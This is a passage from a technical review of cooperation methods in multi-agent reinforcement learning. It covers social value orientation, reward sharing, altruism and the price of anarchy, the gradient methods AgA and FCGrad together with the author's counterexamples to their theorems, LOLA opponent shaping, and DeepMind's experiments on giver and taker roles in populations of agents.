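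The selfishness level also doesn't measure how much welfare is lost without altruism. Apt and Schäfer prove that for any selfishness level above zero and any ratio above 1 of the best possible welfare to the welfare of the best equilibrium, some game has both.

### How much reward players must share

Players can also come to care about each other's payoffs by actually sharing them. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) studies players who sign a contract before the game that commits them to the reward exchange described earlier, with each keeping a share s of its own reward. A player then receives s times its own reward plus (1 − s) times the others' mean reward. Apart from scale, this is linear SVO with tan θ = (1 − s)/s, so every result about one carries over to the other.

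A game's symmetrical self-interest level is the largest share of their own payoffs that players can keep while still making cooperation dominant. A high level means that a little sharing is enough. Willis and colleagues find levels of 3/4 for their Prisoner's Dilemma and 2/3 for their versions of Chicken and the Stag Hunt, which correspond to social value orientation angles of 18.4° and 26.6°. Their Prisoner's Dilemma is the all-or-nothing public goods game on a different scale, so both games have the same angle. In the public goods game, a player who withholds from a contributor keeps three quarters of 1.75 and receives a quarter of 0.75, for a total of 1.5, which is what they would get by contributing.

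Requiring cooperation to be dominant is stricter than requiring a good equilibrium to exist. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0. But a player who expects the other to defect will still defect, unless each player keeps at most 2/3 of its own reward and shares the rest. Dominance is the more useful standard for agents that start with no experience of cooperation.

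Willis and colleagues also prove that s = 1/n resolves every one-shot game that meets their definition of a social dilemma. The definition requires, among other things, that one more cooperator always raises total welfare, whatever the others do. At s = 1/n every player receives the same average of all rewards, so every player prefers to cooperate. In linear SVO, this corresponds to an angle of 45° for two players and 76.0° for five.

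The condition rules out more cases than it seems to. In HarvestPatch, leaving the last apple in a patch does nothing for the group if another agent is about to eat it. In Cleanup, cleaning the river may produce no apples if the pollution is far above the threshold and nobody else helps. In these cases, even an agent that weighs everyone's rewards equally has no reason to cooperate alone.

Sharing equally with everyone can also make players give away more than necessary. Willis and colleagues compare two games for three players in which a defector gains 1 and a cooperator provides 3 to others. In one, the 3 is split between the other two players, and in the other it all goes to the next player in a circle. Equal sharing requires players to give away two fifths of their rewards in both games, but in the circular game a quarter is enough if each player gives it only to the one whose choice affects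 them. SVO averages over all the other agents, so it has the same inefficiency, which grows with the number of agents who don't affect each other.

A contract and an SVO term share the same mathematics, but a contract transfers real rewards, so an exploited cooperator gets some compensation, while an SVO term exists only in the agent's training signal. Willis and colleagues object that a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt such a term, while all the players can gain by signing the contract. This objection matters when agents belong to different owners, but a designer who trains the whole group can impose the term.

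*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the measure to games with many steps. It includes a case where players cooperate partly when s lies between k₂/n and k₁/n, and fully only when s is below k₂/n. A pot whose multiplier falls from k₁ to k₂ after a certain level of contributions would behave this way. With two players and multipliers of 1.5 and 1.2, linear SVO agents would contribute up to that level if their angle exceeded 18.4°, and beyond it only if their angle exceeded 33.7°. A moderate score in an experiment may therefore be the equilibrium for the chosen angle rather than a sign that the agents need more training.

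### When altruism makes the worst equilibrium worse

Putting more weight on others' payoffs has mostly helped in the results so far, but research on congestion games shows that it can also do harm. In a congestion game, players choose sets of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the cost of each resource rises with the number of players using it. The price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium.

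In *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) model altruism as the weight α that a player gives every other player's cost relative to their own, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (everyone counts equally). In linear SVO, α = tan θ/(n − 1). Their work builds on a result by Caragiannis and colleagues (2010) that the price of anarchy is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) when costs rise linearly with the number of users and all players are equally altruistic. This ratio rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for complete altruists.

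A game with three drivers and six roads shows how this happens. On each of the three main roads, the delay equals the number of cars on that road. On each of the three side roads, it is 0.6 times that number. Each driver's short route consists of their own main road and their own side road. Their long route consists of the other two drivers' main roads and the next driver's side road.

If all three take their short routes, each is delayed by 1.6. If all three take their long routes, each is delayed by 0.6 + 2 + 2 = 4.6. If one driver then switches to the short route while the others stay put, that driver's main road has three cars and side road has two, so the driver's delay falls to 3 + 1.2 = 4.2. A selfish driver would switch to save 0.4. But the switch adds 0.6 to the others' delays, so a driver who counts everyone equally stays on the long route. Three such drivers are stuck there because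 any one of them switching alone would raise the total delay, even though switching together would lower it from 13.8 to 4.8.

With selfish drivers, the short routes are the only pure equilibrium. The long routes also become an equilibrium once α reaches 2/3, or 53.1° in linear SVO. The guarantee from Willis and colleagues doesn't apply, because a driver who is the only one to take the short route makes the group worse off. If the side-road factor is 0.5 instead of 0.6, the ratio at full altruism is exactly 3, the bound that Caragiannis and colleagues found.

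The effect depends on the kind of game. *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014), the journal version of this work, covers several classes of games.

| Game | Price of anarchy | From α = 0 to α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion, linear costs | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 to 3 |
| Congestion, linear costs, players too small to matter singly | 4/(3 + 2α − α²) | 1.33 to 1 |
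| Sharing the fixed cost of facilities | n/(1 − α) | n to infinity |
| Valid utility games | 2 | 2 throughout |

Valid utility games model investments that may duplicate each other, and their price of anarchy is a ratio of welfare, not cost. Altruism also helps in congestion games with linear costs if every player picks a single resource from the same list. Caragiannis and colleagues showed that the price of anarchy in these games falls from 4/3 to 1 as altruism increases, provided players do not randomise. Chen and colleagues found in 2011 that if players do randomise, it can come arbitrarily close to 2 at any level of altruism.

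Chen and colleagues explain the harmful cases by the number of people a single move affects. Altruists care about all of them, so they reject some moves that a selfish player would make, and more outcomes become stable. The extra outcomes can be good or bad. For congestion games with linear costs, their upper bound on the price of stability falls from 2 to 1 as α rises to 1, so altruism improves the guarantee for the best equilibrium even though it weakens the guarantee for the worst. The worst-case bound of (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) also holds for the average results of repeated play in which every player learns to avoid regret about its past choices, so learning alone does not rule out the bad cases.

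### Whether players would end up there

A price of anarchy that rises with altruism doesn't mean that making a particular group more altruistic will hurt it. Milchtaich (2021), in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, points out that the price of anarchy describes the worst game in a class, which may be a different game at each level of altruism. He instead studies what happens in one fixed game as the weight on social welfare rises.

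Welfare at equilibrium never falls as altruism increases in congestion games where players can split their traffic between routes and costs are linear, or where each player is too small to affect the others noticeably. When players cannot split their traffic, high altruism can create a bad equilibrium that does not exist at lower levels, as with the three drivers. But staying on the short routes is an equilibrium for those drivers at every level, so they would not move if their altruism rose gradually from zero. Learning agents that begin training with a high angle have not first settled on a good equilibrium, so they may learn the bad one.

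Milchtaich connects the harmful effects of altruism in games generally with unstable equilibria, which players move away from after a small disturbance. He considers altruism weights only up to the point where everyone counts equally, but the tragedy of the commons shows a similar pattern beyond it. At 75°, two linear SVO players have an equilibrium in which each takes 0.149 of the resource. They leave so much unused that welfare is 0.209, below the 0.222 that selfish players get. This equilibrium is unstable because if one player takes slightly more, the other's best reply is to cut back by 2.4 times as much, which leads the first to take even more. Eventually one player takes half the resource and the other takes nothing. Total welfare is then at its maximum of 0.25, but the equality score is 0.5, the lowest possible for two players.

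## What gradient-alignment methods do to the learning update, and what is proved about them

Linear SVO changes an agent's gradient by changing its reward to a fixed weighted sum of its individual reward and the collective reward. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, so the agent follows a fixed mix of its individual gradient and the collective gradient.

### Linear SVO as a fixed mix

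Let g_ind be the gradient of an agent's own return with respect to its own parameters, and g_col the gradient of the mean return of all N agents. The agent's own return makes up 1/N of that mean, and the others' returns make up the rest. In the mix

(1 − β) g_ind + β g_col,

the agent's own return therefore has a total weight of 1 − β + β/N, and the others' mean return has a weight of β(N − 1)/N. Linear SVO gives these two quantities the weights cos θ and sin θ, so the two updates point the same way when

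tan θ = [β(N − 1)/N] / [1 − β + β/N].

| Weight β on the collective gradient | 2 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 0.5 | 18.4° | 31.0° | 33.7° |
| 0.7 | 28.3° | 47.9° | 51.8° |
| 0.8 | 33.7° | 56.3° | 60.6° |
| 1 | 45° | 71.6° | 76.0° |

The conversion holds in the public goods game. As a player contributes more, its own payoff changes with a slope of −0.25 and the mean payoff with a slope of +0.25, so the mixed gradient raises the contribution when β is above 0.5. For two agents, β = 0.5 corresponds to 18.4°, the same threshold found earlier from the reward. If the collective objective is the sum of returns instead of the mean, the formula becomes tan θ = β(N − 1). Angles beyond the last row need a β above 1, which puts a negative weight on the individual gradient.

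Some papers therefore test linear SVO without calling it that. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* has a baseline called Weighted, which uses β = 0.5 in a two-agent coin game, 0.7 in a four-agent Cleanup and 0.8 in a four-agent Harvest. These values correspond to linear SVO at 18.4°, 47.9° and 56.3°. The two methods match exactly only when the gradients are exact. In practice, the baseline estimates the individual and collective values separately, while an SVO agent normally estimates one combined value, so their sampling errors will differ. Angle-penalty SVO has no such equivalent, because its penalty is not a weighted sum of returns.

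A gradient method with a fixed mix has all the theoretical properties of linear SVO, including the bad equilibrium where the three altruistic drivers got stuck. It can differ from linear SVO only by changing the mix during learning or by using information that the first-order gradients don't contain.

### Consensus and symplectic adjustment

The extra information usually comes from second derivatives, which describe how the gradients change as the parameters change. Researchers first used second derivatives in games to stop the learners' parameters from cycling.

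Suppose player 1 chooses w₁ to minimise the loss w₁w₂, while player 2 chooses w₂ to minimise −w₁w₂. (A loss is a return with its sign reversed, so learners step against its gradient.) Stacking each player's gradient for its own parameter gives ξ = (w₂, −w₁). This vector is at a right angle to the line from their position to the equilibrium at (0, 0), so the players circle the equilibrium and, with any fixed step size, spiral away from it.

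Consensus optimisation, which Lars Mescheder, Sebastian Nowozin and Andreas Geiger introduced in 2017, adds the gradient of ½‖ξ‖², half the squared length of ξ. Here that gradient is (w₁, w₂), and stepping against it leads straight to the equilibrium. In other games, the added term also attracts learners to maxima of their losses, because ξ is zero there too. Symplectic gradient adjustment, which David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in 2018, avoids much of this problem. It splits the matrix of second derivatives into symmetric and antisymmetric parts and uses only the antisymmetric part, which causes the circling.

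Neither method makes players cooperate, because both search for equilibria of the players' individual objectives, and in a social dilemma those equilibria are the outcome the designer is trying to avoid. In the public goods game, both methods reduce to selfish training, because payoffs are linear in the contributions and every second derivative is therefore zero. Li and colleagues ran both methods and selfish training on that game and got an average total payoff of between 2.30 and 2.32 from each.

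### How AgA computes its update

Altruistic Gradient Adjustment (AgA), the method of Li and colleagues, applies the second-order idea to the collective loss instead. The update is

ξ_c + λ(ξ + H_c ξ_c).

Here ξ_c is the gradient of the collective loss, and H_c is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of that loss. ξ stacks the players' individual gradients, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The product H_c ξ_c, written h below, is the gradient of ½‖ξ_c‖², the same kind of term as in consensus optimisation.

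At each update, the algorithm goes through five steps:

1. It computes each player's individual gradient with respect to that player's parameters.
2. It computes the gradient of the collective loss with respect to all parameters.
3. It computes h.
4. It gives λ the sign of (ξ_c · h) × ((ξ + h) · h), where the dots are inner products. The designer chooses only the size of λ.
5. It passes the combined vector to an ordinary optimiser, which steps against it.

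The third step differentiates ½‖ξ_c‖² directly, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. The algorithm never builds the full Hessian, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. In the public goods game, a step of AgA took 2.7 times as long as a step of selfish training. For the grid worlds, Li and colleagues applied the adjustment only to the policy network and trained the value network as usual.

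The first factor in the sign rule measures the curvature of the collective loss along its own gradient. It is positive near a stable fixed point (the bottom of a valley) and negative near an unstable one (the top of a hill). The second factor is positive if the adjustment points the same way as h. Stepping against h shortens the collective gradient. Near a stable fixed point, the rule therefore picks the sign of λ that shortens the gradient faster. Near an unstable one, it picks the sign that lengthens the gradient, so that the learners move away from that point.

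All of this depends on the collective loss being curved. If the parameters of the public goods game are the contributions themselves, h is zero, so the sign rule returns zero and AgA becomes ordinary collective training. Any advantage AgA has over collective training in that game must come from something else, such as the function that turns parameters into contributions.

### What a negative λ does to individual interests

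Unlike the public goods game, the tragedy of the commons from the previous section has curvature. Welfare is highest when the two players together take half the resource.

Suppose each player takes 0.255, slightly too much. Each could still earn more by taking more, so each player's individual gradient is −0.235 (negative because the loss falls as the share rises). The collective gradient is 0.02 for each player and h is 0.08, so the adjustment is −0.155. With λ = 1, the update would be −0.135 and both players would take more, moving away from the optimum. The sign rule makes λ negative, so the update becomes 0.175 and both take less.

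If each player takes 0.245, slightly too little, individual and collective interests both favour taking more. The rule leaves λ positive, and the update of −0.365 raises both shares much faster than the collective gradient of −0.02 would. AgA thus uses the players' self-interest when it points towards the collective optimum and reverses it when it points away.

In this example, the collective gradient shrinks to zero at the optimum but the individual gradient does not. When |λ| = 1, the update therefore jumps from about −0.25 just below the optimum to about +0.25 just above it. With a fixed learning rate, the players would keep stepping back and forth across the optimum.

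The size of λ determines how strongly AgA reverses self-interest. If the collective loss is the sum of the individual losses, each player's own return already has a weight of 1 in ξ_c, and adding λξ changes that weight to 1 + λ. If we ignore h, the update can then be read as an SVO angle. At λ = −1, the player's own return has no weight, which corresponds to 90°. Below −1, the update pushes the player to lower its own return.

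Li and colleagues chose |λ| = 100 for their larger experiments. With five agents and the sum as the collective loss, λ = 100 corresponds to an angle of 2.3°, which is almost pure selfishness. At λ = −100 the angle is 177.7°, so the agent works against its own return and gives the others' returns much less weight than its own. These angles indicate only the scale for Cleanup and Harvest, where the collective loss also included a term for even shares. λ also multiplies the term h, which can outweigh the individual gradients where the collective loss is strongly curved.

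The algorithm also computes one sign for the whole group, so an agent whose interests agree with the group's can have its gradient reversed because other agents' interests conflict with it. AgA "aligns" the objectives only in a narrow sense, because individual gradients affect the path of learning but the endpoint is a fixed point of the collective loss.

### Checking AgA's main theorem

Li and colleagues' main theoretical claim is that, near a stable fixed point of the collective loss, the sign rule makes the angle between the update and h no larger than the angle between the plain collective gradient and h, and that near an unstable fixed point it makes the angle no smaller.

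A small counterexample shows that the claim is false as stated. It is a direct calculation from the definitions, not a published result. Take the losses

ℓ₁ = 3w₂² and ℓ₂ = ½w₁² − 2w₂².

They sum to ½w₁² + w₂², which is minimized at (0, 0), a stable fixed point. For small ε > 0, the vectors at (ε, ε/2) are as follows.

| Vector | Value | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Collective gradient ξ_c | (ε, ε) | 45.0° |
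| Individual gradients ξ | (0, −2ε) | −90.0° |
| Second-order term h | (ε, 2ε) | 63.4° |
| Adjustment ξ + h | (ε, 0) | 0.0° |
| AgA update at λ = 1 | (2ε, ε) | 26.6° |

The first factor in the sign rule is 3ε² and the second is ε², so λ is positive. But the angle to h grows from 18.4° for the collective gradient to 36.9° for the AgA update, and it reaches 62.9° at λ = 100. Every positive λ increases the angle, while λ = −0.5 would have aligned the update with h exactly.

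The proof mistakenly treats the length of the update as constant. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. The update's length changes with λ, but the printed proof differentiates only the numerator. Li and colleagues adapted the argument from Balduzzi's work on symplectic adjustment, where this step is valid because the symplectic term is at a right angle to the gradient it adjusts, so adding a little of it barely changes the length. AgA's adjustment need not be at a right angle to the gradient. The proceedings version has the same proof, and the conference poster repeats the claim.

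A small enough step in the counterexample still lowers the collective loss, because the step goes against the update, and the update's inner product with the collective gradient is 3ε², which is positive.

A weaker version of the claim does hold. Near a stable fixed point, AgA shortens the collective gradient ξ_c at least as fast as collective training does, whatever the size of λ. This is because the sign rule guarantees that the inner product of the update with h is at least as large as that of the collective gradient with h, and this inner product is the rate at which a small step reduces ½‖ξ_c‖². In the counterexample, it rises from 3ε² to 4ε². If the collective loss curves upwards in every direction around the fixed point, learners that start close enough will approach it, provided their steps become small enough.

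Welfare can still fall at individual steps under that guarantee. For example, the same collective loss can be split into ℓ₁ = −1.25w₁² + 2w₂² and ℓ₂ = 1.75w₁² − w₂². At the same point, the adjustment is (−1.5ε, ε) and the rule again makes λ positive. Once λ exceeds 4, the step raises the collective loss even though it shortens the collective gradient. At λ = 100 the update is (−149ε, 101ε), so w₁ moves rapidly away from the minimum while w₂ moves towards it. Later λ changes sign, which brings w₁ back, so the learners zigzag.

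Li and colleagues plotted the paths of several methods in a game with two smooth, wavy reward functions. Over 40 steps, the sign rule first made a difference at step 14, and it reduced the number of steps in AgA's path by about 15%. The plot illustrates the mechanism for only one game and one starting point. One player's reward includes the term a₁a₂², which can grow without limit, so the total reward has no maximum for any method to converge to.

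Even a correct version of the theorem would apply only near a fixed point. A designer could not use it to predict which fixed point the learners will reach from a random start, or how much reward each will get there.

### How FCGrad handles conflicts

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (NeurIPS 2025) introduces FCGrad (fair and conflict-aware gradient adjustment), which directly addresses how reward is divided and uses only first-order gradients. Because the objectives are returns, agents use gradient ascent rather than descent.

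Each agent takes the inner product of its individual and collective gradients. If it is zero or positive, the gradients do not conflict, and the agent uses the fixed mix with weight β. If it is negative, a small step along either gradient would lower the other objective. In that case, the agent compares its own expected return with the group's mean, takes the gradient of whichever is lower, and removes the part that conflicts with the other gradient.

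Suppose g_ind = (1, 0) and g_col = (−1, 1), whose inner product is −1. If the agent's own return is the lower, FCGrad projects g_ind onto the line at a right angle to g_col:

(1, 0) − (−1/2)(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5).

This direction improves the agent's own return and leaves the group's return unchanged to first order. If the group's mean is lower, the projection is reversed and gives (0, 1). The table compares the first-order effect of each possible update, per unit of learning rate.

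| Update | Direction | Own return | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish training | (1, 0) | +1 | −1 |
| Collective training | (−1, 1) | −1 | +2 |
| Fixed mix, β = 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 0 | +0.5 |
| PCGrad | (0.25, 0.75) | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| FCGrad, own return lower | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.5 | 0 |
| FCGrad, mean return lower | (0, 1) | 0 | +1 |

FCGrad is based on PCGrad, a method from research on training one network for several tasks. PCGrad removes from each gradient the component along the other and averages the results, so both objectives improve. FCGrad gives up improving both in order to help whichever objective is behind. An agent that has been cleaning the river while others eat will put its own return first, and an agent that has been eating more than its share will put the group's return first, as long as doing so does not reduce its own return to first order.

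FCGrad can also be described as linear SVO with an angle that changes at every step. The projected individual gradient is g_ind plus a positive multiple of g_col, and the projected collective gradient is g_col plus a positive multiple of g_ind, so both are mixes with a β between 0 and 1. In the example, the projected individual gradient (0.5, 0.5) equals g_ind + 0.5 g_col, which gives β = 1/3, or 11.3° for two agents. The projected collective gradient (0, 1) gives β = 0.5, or 18.4°. Because the angle never exceeds the one at which an agent weighs everyone equally, FCGrad never pushes an agent to sacrifice itself the way AgA can with a large negative λ.

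To run the method, each agent trains two value estimates, one for its own return and one for the group's. The agent needs the other agents' rewards but not their observations. The comparison of returns and the test for conflict both use estimates, so an agent can pick the wrong branch when either is borderline.

### What is proved about FCGrad

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* states two theorems about an agent whose objectives are smooth, meaning that their gradients change at a bounded rate. First, a small enough FCGrad step never lowers the agent's own return or the mean return. Second, the gap between these two returns shrinks to zero over time, provided that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and that the agent always eventually meets another conflict while a gap remains. If every agent's return converges to the mean, all agents end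 up with equal returns.

The second theorem requires conflicts to keep occurring. In a conflict, FCGrad raises the lower of the two returns and holds the higher one steady, so the gap narrows. Without a conflict, the fixed mix raises both returns and may widen the gap. The paper acknowledges that conflicts may not keep occurring, and that the choice of β may affect whether they do.

Both theorems need corrections, which again follow from direct calculation. The first leaves out curvature. A step at a right angle to a return's gradient has no first-order effect on that return, but it can still lower that return if the surface curves downward. Suppose the mean return is −½(x² + y²) and the agent's own return is x + y − 10. At (1, 0), the gradients conflict and the agent's own return is lower than the mean, so FCGrad moves along (0, 1). A step of 0.1 lowers the mean return from −0.5 to −0.505,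 and every smaller step lowers it too. This flaw is minor because the decrease shrinks with the square of the step size.

The second theorem fails in a more important case, when the two gradients are exactly opposite, as they are in the public goods game. Projecting one gradient off the other then leaves zero, so neither player's contribution changes. If one player starts by contributing 0.8 and the other 0.2, their payoffs stay at 0.95 and 1.55. The gradients conflict at every step, so the assumption about recurring conflicts holds, but the gap between the payoffs never shrinks.

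In this game, the guarantee on individual returns prevents cooperation, because a method that never lowers a player's own payoff cannot get a selfish pair to contribute. Linear SVO above 18.4° and collective training both can. To produce cooperation, FCGrad needs a game in which an agent can help the group in some way that doesn't lower its own payoff at first. A neural network in Cleanup has thousands of parameters, so its two gradients are unlikely to be exactly opposite, but the update shrinks as they get closer to opposite.

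The proof of the second theorem has another gap, in its bound on how much the non-conflicting steps can widen the difference. The proof assumes step sizes no larger than a multiple of the current difference, but the bound uses this inequality in the opposite direction. Ruling out exactly opposite gradients would therefore not by itself repair the proof.

### When all agents update at once

The theorems about FCGrad cover the case where one agent's parameters change while the others stay fixed. In training, all agents learn at the same time, and the paper extends its conclusions to this case without a separate proof.

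Most of the first guarantee still holds for the mean return. Each agent's update has a nonnegative inner product with that agent's part of the collective gradient. These parts together make up the full collective gradient, so the joint step does not lower the mean return to first order. Curvature can still cause small losses.

FCGrad's guarantee on individual returns does not hold. Suppose one agent can take an action that adds 3 to its own return and subtracts 1 from a second agent's, while the second agent's actions have no effect. The action raises both the first agent's return and the mean return, so the gradients of the two never conflict, and the first agent learns to take the action as often as it can. The second agent's return falls and the gap between the agents grows. FCGrad never corrects this gap because its correction applies only when gradients conflict.

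Players' returns can be equal but low. In the public goods game, two players who contribute nothing continue to contribute nothing under FCGrad, as they do under the 45° angle penalty.

### Opponent shaping

Opponent-shaping methods keep each agent selfish but let it account for the other agents' learning. The term applies even when the "opponent" is a potential partner. SVO, AgA and FCGrad all bring the group's return into an agent's update, whereas a shaping agent tries to make cooperation increase the other agent's return.

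The best-known method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. A LOLA agent predicts the other agent's next gradient step and maximises its own return after that step. The prediction adds a second-order term to the LOLA agent's gradient. This term measures how the LOLA agent's parameters affect what the other agent learns.

In the one-shot public goods game this term is zero, because the first player's contribution does not affect the other player's slope. Shaping requires policies that respond to earlier behaviour.

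Suppose the game repeats, and player 1 contributes a fraction k of whatever player 2 contributed in the previous round. Player 2 contributes c every round and adjusts c by ordinary gradient steps. In the long run, each extra unit player 2 contributes lowers its own payoff by 0.25 and raises it by 0.75k through player 1's response, so player 2 learns to contribute when k is above 1/3. Since 1/3 is the tangent of 18.4°, reciprocity at this threshold gives a selfish player 2 the same incentive as an SVO of 18.4° would.

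An ordinary selfish learner in player 1's position would never raise k, because each unit immediately lowers player 1's payoff by 0.25c. LOLA also accounts for the delayed benefit from player 2's next step. Raising k by one unit raises player 2's slope by 0.75, so player 2's next step increases c by 0.75 times its learning rate. At k = 0, each extra unit of c is worth 0.75 to player 1. If player 2 contributes 0.5, the delayed benefit exceeds the immediate loss when player 2's learning rate is above 0.22. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move.

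Advantage Alignment, a later method by Juan Agustin Duque and colleagues, gets a similar effect without computing second derivatives. It uses the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in the same situation. The method weights the other agent's advantage by how well the agent has done so far in the episode, then adds it to the agent's own advantage. The agent therefore becomes more likely to choose actions that help its partner if it has done well, and actions that hurt its partner if it has done badly. This resembles linear SVO with an angle that rises and falls with the partner's past behaviour, although the agent still aims to maximise its own return.

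Opponent shaping suits agents with different owners because it doesn't require anyone to adopt a collective objective. But LOLA relies on a model of how the other agent learns. When both agents use LOLA, that model is wrong, because each models the other as taking ordinary gradient steps.

Shaping also doesn't protect against exploitation. In the repeated public goods game, player 1 does best with a k only slightly above 1/3. Player 2 then learns to contribute everything and ends with barely more than the 1 it would have had if nobody had contributed. Player 1 gives back about a third and ends with about 1.67. The total rises from 2 under selfish play to about 2.67, but almost all of the gain goes to player 1, who did the shaping.

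## Experiments with populations of agents that have fixed orientations

Theory is enough to work out the stable outcomes for agents with a given orientation, but not to predict which one a group of learners will reach. Researchers at DeepMind ran experiments on this in 2020 and 2023, before AgA and FCGrad existed. They gave each agent a fixed angle throughout training and focused mainly on populations whose agents had different angles.

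### Thirty agents in groups of five

In the 2020 study, McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on HarvestPatch and Cleanup, with the angle penalty as the added reward term. Each episode had five players drawn at random from the population, and 100 such groups played in parallel. Because its partners kept changing, an agent could not rely on any one of them to clean the river.

For each game, the researchers trained 12 uniform populations, in which all 30 agents had the same target angle. The target was 0° in four of these populations, 45° in four and 90° in four. They also trained 80 mixed populations, drawing the targets from a normal distribution with a mean of 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75° and one of four standard deviations between 5.6° and 11.3°. They trained four populations for each of the 20 combinations of mean and standard deviation.

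They had chosen the penalty weight by trying several values on populations of 20 altruists (90°) and keeping the one with the highest collective return, which was 0.2 for HarvestPatch and 0.1 for Cleanup. Every other population then trained with a weight that suited altruists, which may have reduced the performance of some of them.

The table shows the average results after learning had settled.

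| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 | 0.90 | −0.1 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 | 0.94 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
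| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

Different populations did best in the two games. In HarvestPatch, uniform altruists collected a third more than the best mixed populations. In Cleanup, the mixed populations with a mean of 75° collected 3.4 times as much as the uniform altruists.

Populations with a mean orientation of 45° or less earned almost no reward in Cleanup. This fits the theory for the angle penalty, since agents with a 45° target incur no penalty when everyone's rewards are equally low. At 60°, the standard deviation between populations (335.0) was larger than the mean reward, which suggests that some populations learned to keep the river clean and others did not.

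The altruists' high returns went to a minority. An equality score of 0.29 is what a population of 30 would get if about nine agents shared everything evenly and the other 21 had nothing. For the 0.41 in Cleanup, the number is about 12. (The equality scores of the Cleanup populations that earned almost nothing mean little.)

McKee and colleagues therefore also compared median returns. In HarvestPatch, the median averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones (p < 0.001). In Cleanup, it averaged 14.4 in mixed populations and 4.2 in uniform ones (p = 0.020).

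These medians are much smaller than the collective returns, which appear to be sums over all 30 agents. Dividing the mixed populations' average collective return by 30 gives 26.7 in HarvestPatch and 15.1 in Cleanup, close to the medians. For the uniform populations in HarvestPatch, the same division gives 31.2, about twice their median. The altruists account for this gap between mean and median. Their mean return works out to about 52 per agent, but the typical altruist must have earned only about 6, since the other uniform populations shared returns almost evenly.

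### Givers and takers

With a 90° target, an agent aims for an outcome in which the others earn rewards and it earns none. A whole population cannot meet this target, because some agents have to eat the apples. McKee and colleagues found that most of the altruistic agents supported the others, while a small number ate the apples the group produced, against their preferences.

The penalty formula shows why this division suits altruists better than equal shares. The table gives the five agents' total penalty at one step when all five have the same target. These totals are calculated from the formula, not taken from the 2020 study's results.

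| Shared target | Equal shares | One agent gets everything |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0 | 3.93w |
| 75° | 2.62w | 2.36w |
| 90° | 3.93w | 1.57w |

With equal shares, every agent's reward angle is 45°, so each of five altruists misses its target by 45°, or 0.79 radians. If one agent gets everything, only that agent incurs a penalty, because the other four are exactly on target. The total penalty shows how well a division fits the targets, but the agents may not learn the division with the lowest total, because each learns to lower only its own penalty.

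The reward doesn't determine which of several identical agents should be the taker, so chance events early in training may decide it. An agent that happens to eat a lot gets better at eating, while the others get better at supporting it. McKee and colleagues note that these specialists keep doing the same job even when the rest of their group changes completely. They consider this a failure of training because no agent has learned to play the whole game.

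"Social value orientation as a method and a baseline for learning to cooperate in general-sum games" argues that mixed orientations help by breaking the symmetry between agents. In a group of five, an agent with a 60° target meets it by getting about 13% of the total reward. The share is about 6% at 75° and zero at 90°. These shares add up to far less than 100%, so some agent must still take more than its target share, but the agent with the lowest target angle incurs the smallest penalty for this. An agent with a 75° target will have the lowest angle in some groups and the highest in others, which gives it a reason to learn both to eat and to support the others.

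This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. McKee and colleagues did not train a uniform population at 75°, and, based on the penalty table, such a population would probably have much less reason to split than one at 90°. The two totals for 75° are nearly the same, and below about 73° equal shares have the lower total. The mixed populations at 75° may therefore have done well mainly because their targets were high without being extreme.

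The two sets share only one mean angle, 45°, where mixing made little difference. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations earned 98 more on average, but their standard deviation was 236. In Cleanup, both kinds of population earned almost nothing. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles was associated with a higher median return in HarvestPatch when the mean angle was high (p = 0.030), but the corresponding effect in Cleanup was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). The results are good evidence that mixed populations with a high mean angle can combine high returns with fairly even shares, but weaker evidence that mixing is the cause.

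Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of uniform and mixed populations since, but a recent study found the same split between givers and takers. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained five agents on Cleanup with a different learning algorithm and gave them all the same social preference. In one version, each agent's reward rose with the others' average recent reward. The group collected 1,530, compared with 248 for selfish agents, but the poorest agent earned nothing and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning.

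The SVO agents had a similar outcome, with a total return of 1,405 and a minimum of 5. In Harvest, seven SVO agents had a total return of 744, compared with 211 for selfish agents, but their minimum return was 3, compared with 28 for selfish agents.

These agents received their full individual reward plus a linear SVO term, so each still valued its own apples. The split therefore does not require a 90° target. A linear term gives no extra reward for equal shares, and an agent that values the others' apples can stay at the river instead of walking back to the orchard to eat. The same five agents also played together in every episode, which makes it easier to settle into fixed roles than in a population of 30 with changing groups.

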